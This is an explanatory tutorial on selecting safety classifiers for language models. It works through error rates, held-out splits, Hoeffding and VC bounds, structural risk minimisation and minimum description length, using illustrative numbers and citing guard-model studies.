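# Choosing a safety classifier with complexity penalties and held-out data

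## The choice among candidate safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a program that scores a language model's prompt or output for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. In the simplest arrangement, which *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) formalizes, the classifier checks the user's request. If it labels the request safe, the model answers as usual; otherwise the system returns a fixed refusal. Many systems also check the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which checks whether the request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the response is unsafe given the request.

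A developer choosing a safety classifier usually has many candidates and a limited number of labelled examples, which are prompts and outputs that somebody has already judged harmful or benign. Choosing a rule from a finite sample is a central problem of statistical learning theory, and there is always a risk that a poor candidate looks good by chance. Structural risk minimisation and minimum description length guard against this by penalising each candidate for its complexity. The alternative is to compare the candidates on examples not used in training. Both approaches use the same few definitions.

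### Kinds of candidate

The candidate that needs the least computation is a linear probe. While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of requests for help with cyberattacks, describes a basic version that averages this sum over all the tokens of a text. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, puts a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter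 Gemma 3 as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion per token.

A developer can also give a second language model the text and written instructions for classifying it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content and reason before deciding. The developer can then change the policy by editing a document, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples would need retraining. However, *LPG* (2026) reports that guards which write out their reasoning are more than ten times slower, which is too slow for real-time moderation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

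Fine-tuned guard models are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled conversations, typically so that they answer "safe" or "unsafe" as their next word. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Lek and colleagues trained a less typical guard on 40,000 examples. It scores how well the text fits each label and flags the text when the score for "unsafe" is higher than the score for "safe".

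A cascade combines a cheap classifier with an expensive one. In the version that Kramár and colleagues define, a probe scores every text. The system passes texts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. Their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower test error, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

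For statistical purposes, a classifier is not a candidate until its threshold is fixed. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 catches more harmful texts than the same probe at 0.9, but it also flags more benign ones. In *GuardNet* (2026), a sweep over thresholds raised the F1 score of one set of networks from 0.77 to 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of harmful examples caught. Some classifiers produce scores that leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When the threshold had to keep false alarms to 1% of benign inputs, the guard retained only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

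So the number of candidates grows faster than the number of programs. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts every combination of method, threshold and calibration budget as a separate candidate that its guarantee must cover. Other settings also multiply the candidates. Kramár and colleagues tried eight further wordings of their detection prompt and trained each probe architecture from 100 random starting points.

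The discussion from here on uses one numerical example. A developer has 50 candidates, which might be ten scoring programs at five thresholds each. There are 100,000 labelled training examples (m) and 10,000 held-out examples (n), of which 2,000 are harmful and 8,000 benign. Figures calculated from this example are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

### Error rates

The risk of a classifier h is the probability that it errs on a new example from a stated distribution. If x is the text and y its correct label,

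R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

Nobody can observe this number directly, but a developer can observe the empirical risk, the share of errors on a given sample. Two narrower rates matter at least as much: the miss rate (the share of harmful examples the classifier lets through) and the false-positive rate (the share of benign examples it flags).

Suppose one of the 50 candidates misses 200 of the 2,000 harmful held-out examples and flags 80 of the 8,000 benign ones. Its miss rate on the sample is 10%, its false-positive rate is 1%, and its empirical risk is 280 in 10,000, or 2.8%. If both rates stay the same on traffic where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its risk falls to about 1.0%, nearly all of it from false positives. A program that never flags anything would have a risk of 0.1% on that traffic, so choosing by risk alone would favor a program that catches no harmful prompts.

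Real guard models come close to this. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts. The Llama Guard models passed 97–99% of the benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Stronger candidates also trade misses against false alarms. In tests by Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and flagged 14.09% of benign security questions that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompt, missed 16.01% and flagged 6.71%. Which of the two is better depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and no theorem determines that. The DeepMind team chose weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on the attack-like questions.

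### Overfitting and the three-way split

The candidate that makes the fewest errors on 100,000 labelled training examples can still perform badly on new texts. For example, a program could store all 100,000 texts with their labels, return the stored label whenever it meets one of them, and answer "benign" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but it would miss practically every harmful new text, so its risk would be about 20% if a fifth of new texts were harmful. A linear probe that errs on 3% of the training examples and slightly more than 3% of new ones is far better, despite its higher training error. Overfitting is the gap between a classifier's performance on the sample that shaped it and its performance on new examples.

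Even without memorising, a classifier can do better on the sample than on new examples, because selection alone can produce the gap. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains this with a team that needs an archer for a competition. If every archer takes one trial shot and the team sends whoever shot best, then with enough poor archers, one of them will probably have hit the bullseye by luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has a more exact version, in which classifiers guess at random and only those that happen to beat chance on the sample get to vote. With 10,000 examples and 25 of these lucky guessers, direct calculation shows that the vote is right on about 51.6% of the sample, but on new examples it is right only half the time.

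The usual defence is to split the labelled examples into a training set and two held-out sets, a selection set and a final test set. The developer fits each candidate's weights on the training set, compares the candidates on the selection set and chooses one, then uses the final test set once to estimate the chosen classifier's error rates. The final test set is necessary because the winner's score on the selection set probably owes something to luck and is likely to overstate how well it performs.

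Kramár and colleagues followed this pattern with their 100 starting points. For each architecture, they chose the probe with the lowest weighted error on the selection data and reported its error on the test data. The training, selection and test sets shared no prompts. Choosing this probe instead of the middle-ranked one lowered the test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. They also report that the probe with the best test result was often much better than the one they had chosen. Reporting that probe's test error would have been too optimistic, because the probe would have been chosen using the same test data.

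The name of a data split is not a reliable guide to how it was used. Some of the project's older records label the thousand test examples in *AdaGuard* (2026) as "validation" data, although the choice between saved versions of the model relied on different examples. Seldin makes the point in a section heading: "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" The rule is easiest to break when setting thresholds. *GuardNet* warns against tuning them on the final test set because the resulting error rates are too low. Kramár and colleagues swept the thresholds of their cascades on test data, and defend this by noting that they varied only one parameter. That is a fair reason to expect a small bias, but the best points on those curves were still selected using the test data.

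### What one measured error rate is worth

Estimating the risk from a sample relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Conversations picked at random from a month's log meet this assumption. Ten rewordings of one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) are not independent, because a classifier that misses one will probably miss the others.

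Take a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data. Each held-out example then contributes a 1 if the classifier errs on it and a 0 if it does not, and the empirical risk, written R̂(h), is the average of n independent numbers whose expected value is R(h). For such averages Hoeffding's inequality gives

P[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure that the developer will accept, and solving for the margin gives

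ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the measured overall error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true risk at 95% confidence. A measured error of 2.8% therefore puts the true risk between 1.4% and 4.2%. The 95% means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn held-out sets would give a measured error further from the true risk than this margin.

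*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) notes that any two of confidence, sample size and margin determine the third. A margin of one point requires 18,445 examples, and a margin of half a point requires 73,778, because halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. If the developer split the 10,000 held-out examples evenly between selection and the final test, the margin on the final test would widen to 1.9 points.

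The formula does not include the classifier's size. The margin is the same for a probe with a few thousand weights and a guard model with eight billion, because neither was trained on the held-out data. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this when it fixes one classifier and requires a held-out sample independent of the training set. The guarantee does not cover training error, because training fitted the classifier to those examples.

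For a safety classifier, the 1.4-point margin is less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to the overall error on a mixture in which one text in five is harmful. The miss rate is estimated from only the 2,000 harmful examples, which gives a margin of 3.0 points, and the false-positive rate from the 8,000 harmless ones, which gives 1.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that classifiers refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats. A margin of 1.5 points is nearly useless for checking a target that small, though exact intervals are much narrower when errors are rare.

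There is also the matter of the other 49 candidates. Hoeffding's inequality covers one classifier that the developer named in advance, and the tool for covering several at once is the union bound:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₖ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₖ).

If each A is the event that one candidate's measured error is too far from its true error, the sum of the events' probabilities limits the chance that this happens for any candidate. The guarantee becomes less precise as the number of candidates grows.

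All of this applies to random draws from a distribution that the developer should be able to name, such as the English-language chats on one product in one month. *ShiftGuard* states that its guarantee holds if the calibration examples and the future ones are i.i.d. draws from one population. Kramár and colleagues deliberately departed from this condition. They used ordinary benign prompts unrelated to coding in the selection data and only coding prompts in the corresponding test data, so a margin computed on the first would not carry over to the second. Accuracy can differ greatly between sources of prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate of the ten guards in Young's comparison, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but 33.8% of the 145 written for the study. Later sections examine whether the condition holds for correlated examples, examples from other sources,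 and inputs that an adversary writes.

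## How structural risk minimisation penalises capacity

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cannot on their own bound the gap between a probe's training error and its true error, because training chooses among infinitely many weight settings after seeing the examples. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, addresses this by measuring the capacity, or flexibility, of a whole class of classifiers. It then picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with its class's capacity.

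### Shattering and VC dimension

Each of m texts could be harmful or benign, so there are 2^m ways to label them. A class of classifiers shatters the texts if, for each labelling, some classifier in the class produces it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set of texts it can shatter. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite.

A scoring program with an adjustable threshold defines a class of classifiers with VC dimension 1. The class shatters any single text, because a threshold below the text's score flags it and a threshold above the score lets it pass. It cannot shatter two texts, because no threshold flags the one with the lower score, say 0.3, and passes the one with the higher score, say 0.7.

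A linear classifier on two features draws a straight line through a plane and flags every text on one side. Three texts at the corners of a triangle can receive all eight labellings, but four texts cannot receive all sixteen, wherever they lie, so the VC dimension is 3. If the four texts form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one text lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

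A linear classifier with d features and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of d + 1. It can shatter d + 1 texts if one text is zero on every feature and each of the others has a value of one on a single feature of its own. The threshold determines the label of the first text, and each weight then determines the label of one other. Any d + 2 texts can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary can separate.

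The basic probe is a linear classifier of the averaged activations. A probe that reads 32 activation values has VC dimension 33, and one that reads 4,096 has 4,097. Counting adjustable numbers gives the VC dimension here, but not in general. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard counterexample of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension. The program that memorises its training texts also comes from a class of infinite VC dimension, since a lookup table can assign any labels to any texts.

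### One bound for every classifier in the class

Sterkenburg points out that a law of large numbers for one fixed classifier is too weak here, because the algorithm can return a different classifier for each sample. A guarantee that covers every classifier in the class at once solves this problem. If all the training errors are probably close to the corresponding risks, then the training error of whichever classifier the algorithm returns is probably close to its risk too.

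Such a guarantee is possible for an infinite class because classifiers that agree on every text in a sample make the same errors on it, so the union bound can run over the finitely many labellings instead of the classifiers. The usual proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so the bound depends on the number of labellings the class can produce on 2m texts. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, use the fact that this number is at most (2em/V)^V for a class of VC dimension V. For the 32-feature probes and m = 100,000, the limit is about 10^139 labellings, out of roughly 10^60,206 conceivable ones. The probability of a large gap for any one labelling shrinks exponentially as m grows, which is enough to outweigh a number of that size.

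Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, state a bound of this kind that Vapnik published in 1982. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class of VC dimension V satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| < 2·√( ( V(ln(2m/V) + 1) + ln(9/δ) ) / m ).

Here R̂(h) is the error on the training sample. The examples must be i.i.d., V must be smaller than m, and m must be larger than 4. The bound holds regardless of how the algorithm found the classifier. It also holds when some labels are wrong, but R(h) is then the rate of disagreement with the noisy labels. If annotators flip each label independently with probability η, Kearns and colleagues give that rate as (1 − 2η) times the true risk, plus η. With 5% of labels flipped, a classifier whose true risk is 3% would disagree with the labels 7.7% of the time.

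In the running example, with m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11.4 percentage points for 32-feature probes. For 4,096-feature probes it is 89.5 points, which is vacuous because a coin toss has a risk of only 50%. A program that never flags anything is a stricter comparison. Its risk is 20% if a fifth of the texts are harmful, as in the held-out data, and the bound exceeds 20 points for any probe with more than 116 features. The developer would need about 16 million labelled examples to bring the bound for 4,096 features down to 10 points.

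These figures apply to the overall error. A separate bound on the miss rate can use only the harmful training examples. If there are 20,000 of them, the bound for 32-feature probes rises to 23 points.

### The procedure

SRM starts with a sequence of classes, ordered from small to large, each usually containing the one before. The developer has to fix the sequence before looking at the labels. For probes, the classes might use the first 8, 32, 128, 512 and 4,096 features of a fixed list.

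The next step is to divide δ, the total probability of failure, among the classes. Each class k gets a weight w_k, and the weights add up to at most 1. Class k's bound may fail with probability at most w_k·δ, so by the union bound, the probability that any bound fails is at most δ. *Model selection and structural risk minimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) suggests equal weights when there are finitely many classes, though a developer can give more weight to a class that seems likelier to contain the best classifier. For an infinite sequence of classes, *Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) gives 6/(π²k²) as a typical choice, because these weights add up to exactly 1.

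The developer then finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class and adds that class's penalty, which is Vapnik's bound with w_k·δ in place of δ. The developer keeps the classifier with the lowest sum. The table shows this calculation for the five classes of probes, with δ/5 = 0.01 for each. The training errors are hypothetical, and the penalties are calculated from the formula.

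| Features | VC dimension | Lowest training error | Penalty (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 14.0% | 6.5 | 20.5% |
| 32 | 33 | 5.0% | 11.4 | 16.4% |
| 128 | 129 | 3.5% | 20.8 | 24.3% |
| 512 | 513 | 2.8% | 37.8 | 40.6% |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 1.0% | 89.5 | 90.5% |

SRM chooses the 32-feature probe, and the developer can say with 95% confidence that its risk is below 16.4%. The developer doesn't need to train the larger probes, because Sutherland's version of the algorithm stops once the penalty of every remaining class exceeds the lowest sum so far. The 128-feature penalty alone is above 16.4 points.

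Dividing δ raises the penalty very little, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Splitting it five ways raises the 32-feature penalty from 11.41 to 11.44 points. Choosing features by their performance raises it more. If the developer searched all 4,096 features for the best 32, each possible subset would be a separate class, and there are about 10^80 subsets. With δ divided equally among them, the penalty rises to 14.3 points. That is still far below 89.5, so searching for a few good features can be worthwhile.

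Krishnamurthy proves that SRM competes with every class in the sequence at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier ĥ satisfies

R(ĥ) ≤ min over k of [ lowest risk in class k + 2 × penalty of class k ].

The risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus the penalty for its class. SRM minimises this sum, so it is no more than the lowest training error in any other class k plus that class's penalty. The lowest training error in class k is at most the lowest risk in that class plus the same penalty. A developer who uses SRM therefore does almost as well as one who knew from the start which class to use and had the same kind of bound for it.

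The guarantee is weak when the penalties are this large. If the best 32-feature probe had a risk of 5%, the chosen classifier's risk would be guaranteed only to be at most 27.9%, which is worse than never flagging anything. Sutherland gives a tighter version that compares the chosen classifier with one fixed competitor. This reduces the second penalty to a Hoeffding margin, about 0.4 percentage points here, and lowers the bound to 16.8%, with 90% confidence if each part may fail with probability 5%.

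### Why the penalty is too large

Vapnik's bound holds for every distribution of texts and labels, so it has to be large enough for the least favourable one. Lugosi and Nobel (1998), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, describe a case where this is extremely pessimistic. If the inputs can take only a fixed number of distinct values, only a classifier's labels for those values matter, however rich its class may be, but a penalty computed from the VC dimension does not reflect this. A moderation system that mostly receives a few hundred stock prompts would be close to this case. Sterkenburg adds that experiments published in 1992 had already found that much smaller samples can be enough in practice.

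The bound also covers every classifier in the class, including many that no reasonable training method would produce. Kearns and colleagues attributed the logarithmic factor in Vapnik's selection rule to this kind of caution and left the factor out of the rule they tested.

The square root also makes the penalty larger than necessary when some classifier in the class makes no errors. In that case, better bounds shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. For the 32-feature probes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 1/m bound gives 0.03 points and the 1/√m bound gives 1.8. Sutherland and Krishnamurthy both warn that SRM with the slower bound cannot take advantage of such an easy problem.

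An excessive penalty can make SRM choose a worse classifier. Suppose the 32-feature probe in the table has a true risk of 5.1% and the 512-feature probe 3.2%. SRM would still choose the first, since the penalties differ by 26 points and the training errors by only 2.2. Both sets of lecture notes object that the quality of the chosen classifier then depends on how good a bound someone has proved. The size of the penalty can therefore be quite arbitrary. The inequality that Bartlett and colleagues start from limits only how far the risk can exceed the training error, which is the direction a developer worries about. For the same probes and data, it gives penalties about half as large: 5.7 points for 32 features and 44.8 for 4,096.

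### Penalties estimated from the data

A developer can measure how much a class overfits on the actual training texts. Lugosi and Nobel do this by splitting the data in half. On the first half, they look for a small set of classifiers such that every member of the class behaves much like one of them. The penalty depends on how many classifiers this takes, and they use the second half to choose among them. The result is almost as good as if the developer had known the difficulty of each class under the true distribution, and the method can succeed even for some classes of infinite VC dimension. However, they acknowledge that finding the smallest such set is generally not computationally feasible.

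Bartlett and colleagues found a penalty that a developer can compute by ordinary training. The penalty, called the maximal discrepancy, is the largest value, over all classifiers in the class, of the error on the first half of the training examples minus the error on the second half. Both halves come from the same distribution, so a large difference can only be due to chance, and a class that contains such a classifier can overfit. To compute the penalty, the developer flips every label in the first half, leaves the second half unchanged and trains as usual. If the lowest error on this altered data is e, the maximal discrepancy is 1 − 2e.

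Suppose the lowest error on the altered data is 49% for the 32-feature probes and 40% for the 4,096-feature probes. The discrepancies would then be 2 and 20 points. The theory also requires an allowance for chance, which is 2.4 points for 100,000 examples when each of five classes may fail with probability 0.01. The penalties would therefore be 4.4 and 22.4 points, compared with 11.4 and 89.5 from the VC dimension. A class that could fit the altered labels perfectly would receive a penalty of at least 100 points.

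A single split into halves is itself partly a matter of luck. The second method in the paper tosses a coin for each example to decide whether to flip its label, trains on the result, and averages over many rounds of tosses. The penalty is

M = E[ max over h of (2/m) · Σ σ_i · ℓ_i(h) ],

where ℓ_i(h) is 1 if h errs on example i and 0 otherwise, each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average is over the coin tosses with the training examples held fixed. Half of this quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample. The allowance for chance falls from 2.4 points to 1.5.

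Calculating the penalty takes 100 extra training runs with five classes and 20 rounds of coin tosses. That adds little computing time for linear probes, but would add a lot for a fine-tuned guard model with billions of weights. The theorems also assume that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which is often computationally difficult even for linear classifiers. Probe training normally minimises a smoother quantity instead. If it misses the classifier with the largest discrepancy, the penalty comes out too small and the guarantee may fail. Bartlett and colleagues partly address this problem by noting that when the algorithm in effect searches a smaller class, and searches the same one in both runs, the theorem applies to that smaller class.

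Some penalties computed from data are too large to be useful at this sample size. The same paper includes one for linear classifiers that depends on the margin, the distance between the boundary and the correctly classified texts, and is unaffected by the number of features. With its published constants and 100,000 examples, this penalty exceeds 100 points even in the most favourable case. Another theorem in the paper replaces the square root with the faster 1/m rate, but one of its remaining terms is 13,096/m, or 13 points here, compared with 0.9 points in the slower version. According to the paper, the constants have not been optimised.

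Developers often use a method close to SRM without calling it that. Sutherland orders linear classifiers by the size of their weights instead of the number of features, with the maximum size doubling from one class to the next. The Rademacher penalty then grows roughly in proportion to that size, so SRM approximately minimises the training loss plus a constant times the size of the weights. This is very close to regularised logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. This connection gives a reason to penalise large weights in a 4,096-feature probe, although the resulting guarantee applies to the logistic loss, a smooth measure of fit, and developers usually choose the constant by trial and error.

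### What the argument says for simplicity

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Writers on machine learning often cite results like Vapnik's to defend it. Sterkenburg argues that these results support a preference for simplicity, but a narrower one than the principle suggests.

The bound penalises the complexity of a class of classifiers and has no term for the complexity of an individual one. Fifty guard models with billions of weights each, all fixed before anyone sees the data, form a class that can shatter at most five texts, because shattering six would take 64 different classifiers. By this measure, this class is simpler than the class of 32-feature probes. Minimum description length measures the complexity of a single classifier by the number of bits needed to describe it, but the result depends on the language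 of the description.

The guarantee is also relative to the class. The chosen classifier's risk is the lowest risk available in the class plus the excess risk from failing to find the best member. Low capacity limits the excess but not the lowest risk. If recognising a cyberattack request takes information that the 32 features lack, every 32-feature probe will have high risk, and the bound will only certify that its training error is similarly high.

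The theory also does not show that simple classifiers are more often right. Sterkenburg agrees with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who criticised the claim that the simpler of two classifiers with equal training error probably has the lower risk. The "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory imply that for every domain where the simpler classifier is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. The remaining argument for simplicity is that it is a means to an end. Someone who wants a guarantee from a limited sample needs a class of limited capacity, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. This is a reason to choose the simplest class that prior knowledge allows. The prior-knowledge condition is necessary because the simplest class of all contains a single classifier and leaves nothing to learn.

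SRM makes the condition less demanding. The developer does not have to know in advance that 32 features are enough, because a high training error counts against a class that is too small. The developer still needs some prior judgement to choose the sequence of classes and its weights. In the running example, the case for the 32-feature probe is that 100,000 examples support a firmer statement about its error than about the error of larger alternatives. Whether 32 features are enough to recognise harmful requests is an empirical question, and the 5% training error is the only evidence SRM uses to answer it.

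## How minimum description length penalises long descriptions

The VC dimension is a property of a whole class of classifiers, so every 32-feature probe receives the same penalty. Minimum description length (MDL) penalises each classifier separately, according to the number of bits needed to state it. The method is based on the idea that any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data in fewer symbols than it takes to write them out. Jorma Rissanen developed MDL from 1978 onwards. Grunwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, names work by Solomonoff (1964) and by Wallace and Boulton (1968) as its precursors.

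### The two-part code

Suppose two people both have the 100,000 training texts, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other. Sending every label separately takes 100,000 bits. The sender could instead send a classifier and a list of the texts it mislabels. The receiver would run the classifier on all the texts and reverse its labels for the texts on the list, which would recover every correct label.

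If the classifier h makes k errors on m texts, there are C(m, k) sets of texts that the list could name, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The list therefore takes log₂ C(m, k) bits. With L(h) for the number of bits that state the classifier, the total is

L(h) + log₂ C(m, k).

The MDL rule chooses the classifier with the smallest total. Grünwald and Langford note in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that MDL for classification has no single definition, but that most implementations are essentially equivalent to this rule. Strictly, the receiver also needs to know k, which takes at most 17 more bits here.

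Memorising the training labels gains nothing under this rule. If 20,000 of the training texts are harmful, a program that never flags anything takes almost no bits to describe, but listing its errors takes about 72,200 bits. A program that stores every label makes no errors, but its description also takes about 72,200 bits because it contains the labels. A useful classifier has to need fewer bits than this for its description and errors combined.

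The table applies the rule to the five probes from the discussion of SRM, with the same hypothetical training errors. The code uses 3 bits to identify which of the five sizes the probe has, then 8 bits for each weight and 8 for the threshold. Eight bits is a sensible precision for this sample, since Grunwald reports that the best precision for well-behaved classes is about ½ log₂ m bits per parameter, which is 8.3 bits for 100,000 examples. The calculation assumes that rounding the weights doesn't change the training errors.

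| Features | Bits for the probe | Training error | Bits for the errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 | 14.0% | 58,416 | 58,491 |
| 32 | 267 | 5.0% | 28,632 | 28,899 |
| 128 | 1,035 | 3.5% | 21,881 | 22,916 |
| 512 | 4,107 | 2.8% | 18,419 | 22,526 |
| 4,096 | 32,779 | 1.0% | 8,073 | 40,852 |

The MDL rule chooses the 512-feature probe. Going from 128 features to 512 adds 3,072 bits to the probe's description, but it removes 700 errors and so shortens the list by 3,462 bits. Going to 4,096 features would shorten the list by another 10,346 bits but add 28,672 bits to the description.

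### Why a code is also a prior

The receiver has to know where the description of the classifier ends and the list of errors begins. A prefix-free code makes this possible, because no codeword in it is the beginning of another. Three candidates could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, for example. Short codewords are scarce in such a code: once 0 is taken, every other codeword has to start with 1. Kraft's inequality expresses this scarcity exactly. In any prefix-free code,

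Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all the classifiers.

To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin repeatedly, writing down 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and stopping as soon as the string is a codeword. The probability of producing a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). The same tosses cannot produce two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The numbers 2^(−L(h)) can therefore serve as a prior, a set of weights that the developer gives to the classifiers before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) build a prior from description lengths in this way in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. Conversely, any prior P whose values add up to at most 1 has a corresponding prefix-free code in which h takes log₂(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up. Choosing a code is thus equivalent to choosing a prior, and shortening a classifier's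 description by one bit doubles its prior weight.

A prior in this sense need not express a belief. Grunwald stresses that one can use a code without believing that the matching probabilities describe how the data arose. A developer may give a probe a short codeword just because the probe takes little compute to run.

### The Occam bound

A short code for the training labels does not by itself guarantee anything about new texts. The guarantee comes from a theorem that Grünwald and Langford call the Occam's Razor Bound and trace to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

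R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2m) ).

The proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is

P[ R(h) > R̂(h) + ε ] ≤ exp(−2mε²).

SRM divides δ among classes of classifiers, while minimum description length gives each classifier h its own share, δ·P(h). Setting exp(−2mε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the penalty in the bound. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one classifier is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ because the priors sum to at most 1. The list of classifiers can be infinite, as long as they can be numbered.

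If M classifiers all have the same prior, ln(1/P(h)) is ln M. Alquier (2021) derives this case step by step in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* and attributes the logarithm to having to learn which of the M is best. For a classifier described in L bits, ln(1/P(h)) is L·ln 2, or about 0.69 L. The penalty grows with the square root of the description length, so a description four times as long roughly doubles it.

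An unequal prior lets the developer reduce the penalty for a favoured candidate while raising the others' penalties only slightly. With 50 candidates and equal priors, each candidate's penalty is 0.59 percentage points for m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. If the developer gives one candidate a prior of 1/2 and splits the rest evenly among the others, its penalty falls to 0.43 points and the other candidates' penalties rise to 0.62.

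The developer has to fix the code before seeing the labelled examples. Suppose instead that the developer trains first and then gives the one-bit codeword 0 to the program that memorised the training set. The program's training error is zero, so the formula would put its risk below 0.43%, although its true risk is about 20%. The proof no longer holds because the shares δ·P(h) now depend on the same sample that determined which classifiers look good. Grunwald makes a similar point that the MDL rule would reduce to choosing the best fit if the code could change to suit the data.

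The code may depend on labelled examples that are not used to compute the bound. The developer could use 20,000 of the 100,000 examples to find a good code and compute the bound on the other 80,000. Using fewer examples for the bound raises the penalty for any given description by about 12%, so the split lowers the penalty overall if the new code shortens the description by more than about a fifth.

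The choice of description language matters at this sample size. Solomonoff proved that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, whatever the data. This constant matters little for very large samples, but with 100,000 examples, a constant of 10,000 bits would raise the penalty from 0.4 points to 18.6 for a classifier that otherwise took no bits to describe. Also, no program can find the length of the shortest program for every input. Rissanen addressed this by using more restricted codes whose lengths can be calculated.

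### Penalties for probes, prompts and adapters

The next table gives the penalty for several kinds of candidate, with m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. The prompts are instructions to a judge, a language model that classifies each text. The code for prompts gives each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability and assumes that the developer fixed the prompt's length in advance. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original language model unchanged. All the figures are direct calculations from the Occam bound.

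| Candidate | Description length (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 listed candidates | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 32-feature probe, 8 bits per number | 267 | 3.1 |
| 16-token judge prompt | 271 | 3.1 |
| 50-token judge prompt | 848 | 5.4 |
| 4,096-feature probe, 8 bits per number | 32,779 | 33.7 |
| Adapter with 10 million 4-bit weights | 40,000,000 | 1,177 |

The penalty of 0.6 points applies only if the 50 candidates existed before the developer saw the 100,000 examples, which may be true of guard models from other companies. If the developer fitted the candidates to these examples, the list depends on the sample, so the code has to describe the fitted weights.

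For the 32-feature probe, the Occam penalty is about a quarter of the 11.4-point penalty in Vapnik's bound. Rounding the weights to 8 bits accounts for much of the difference, because it leaves only about 10^79 possible probes of this size. With 64 bits for each number, the Occam penalty would be 8.6 points.

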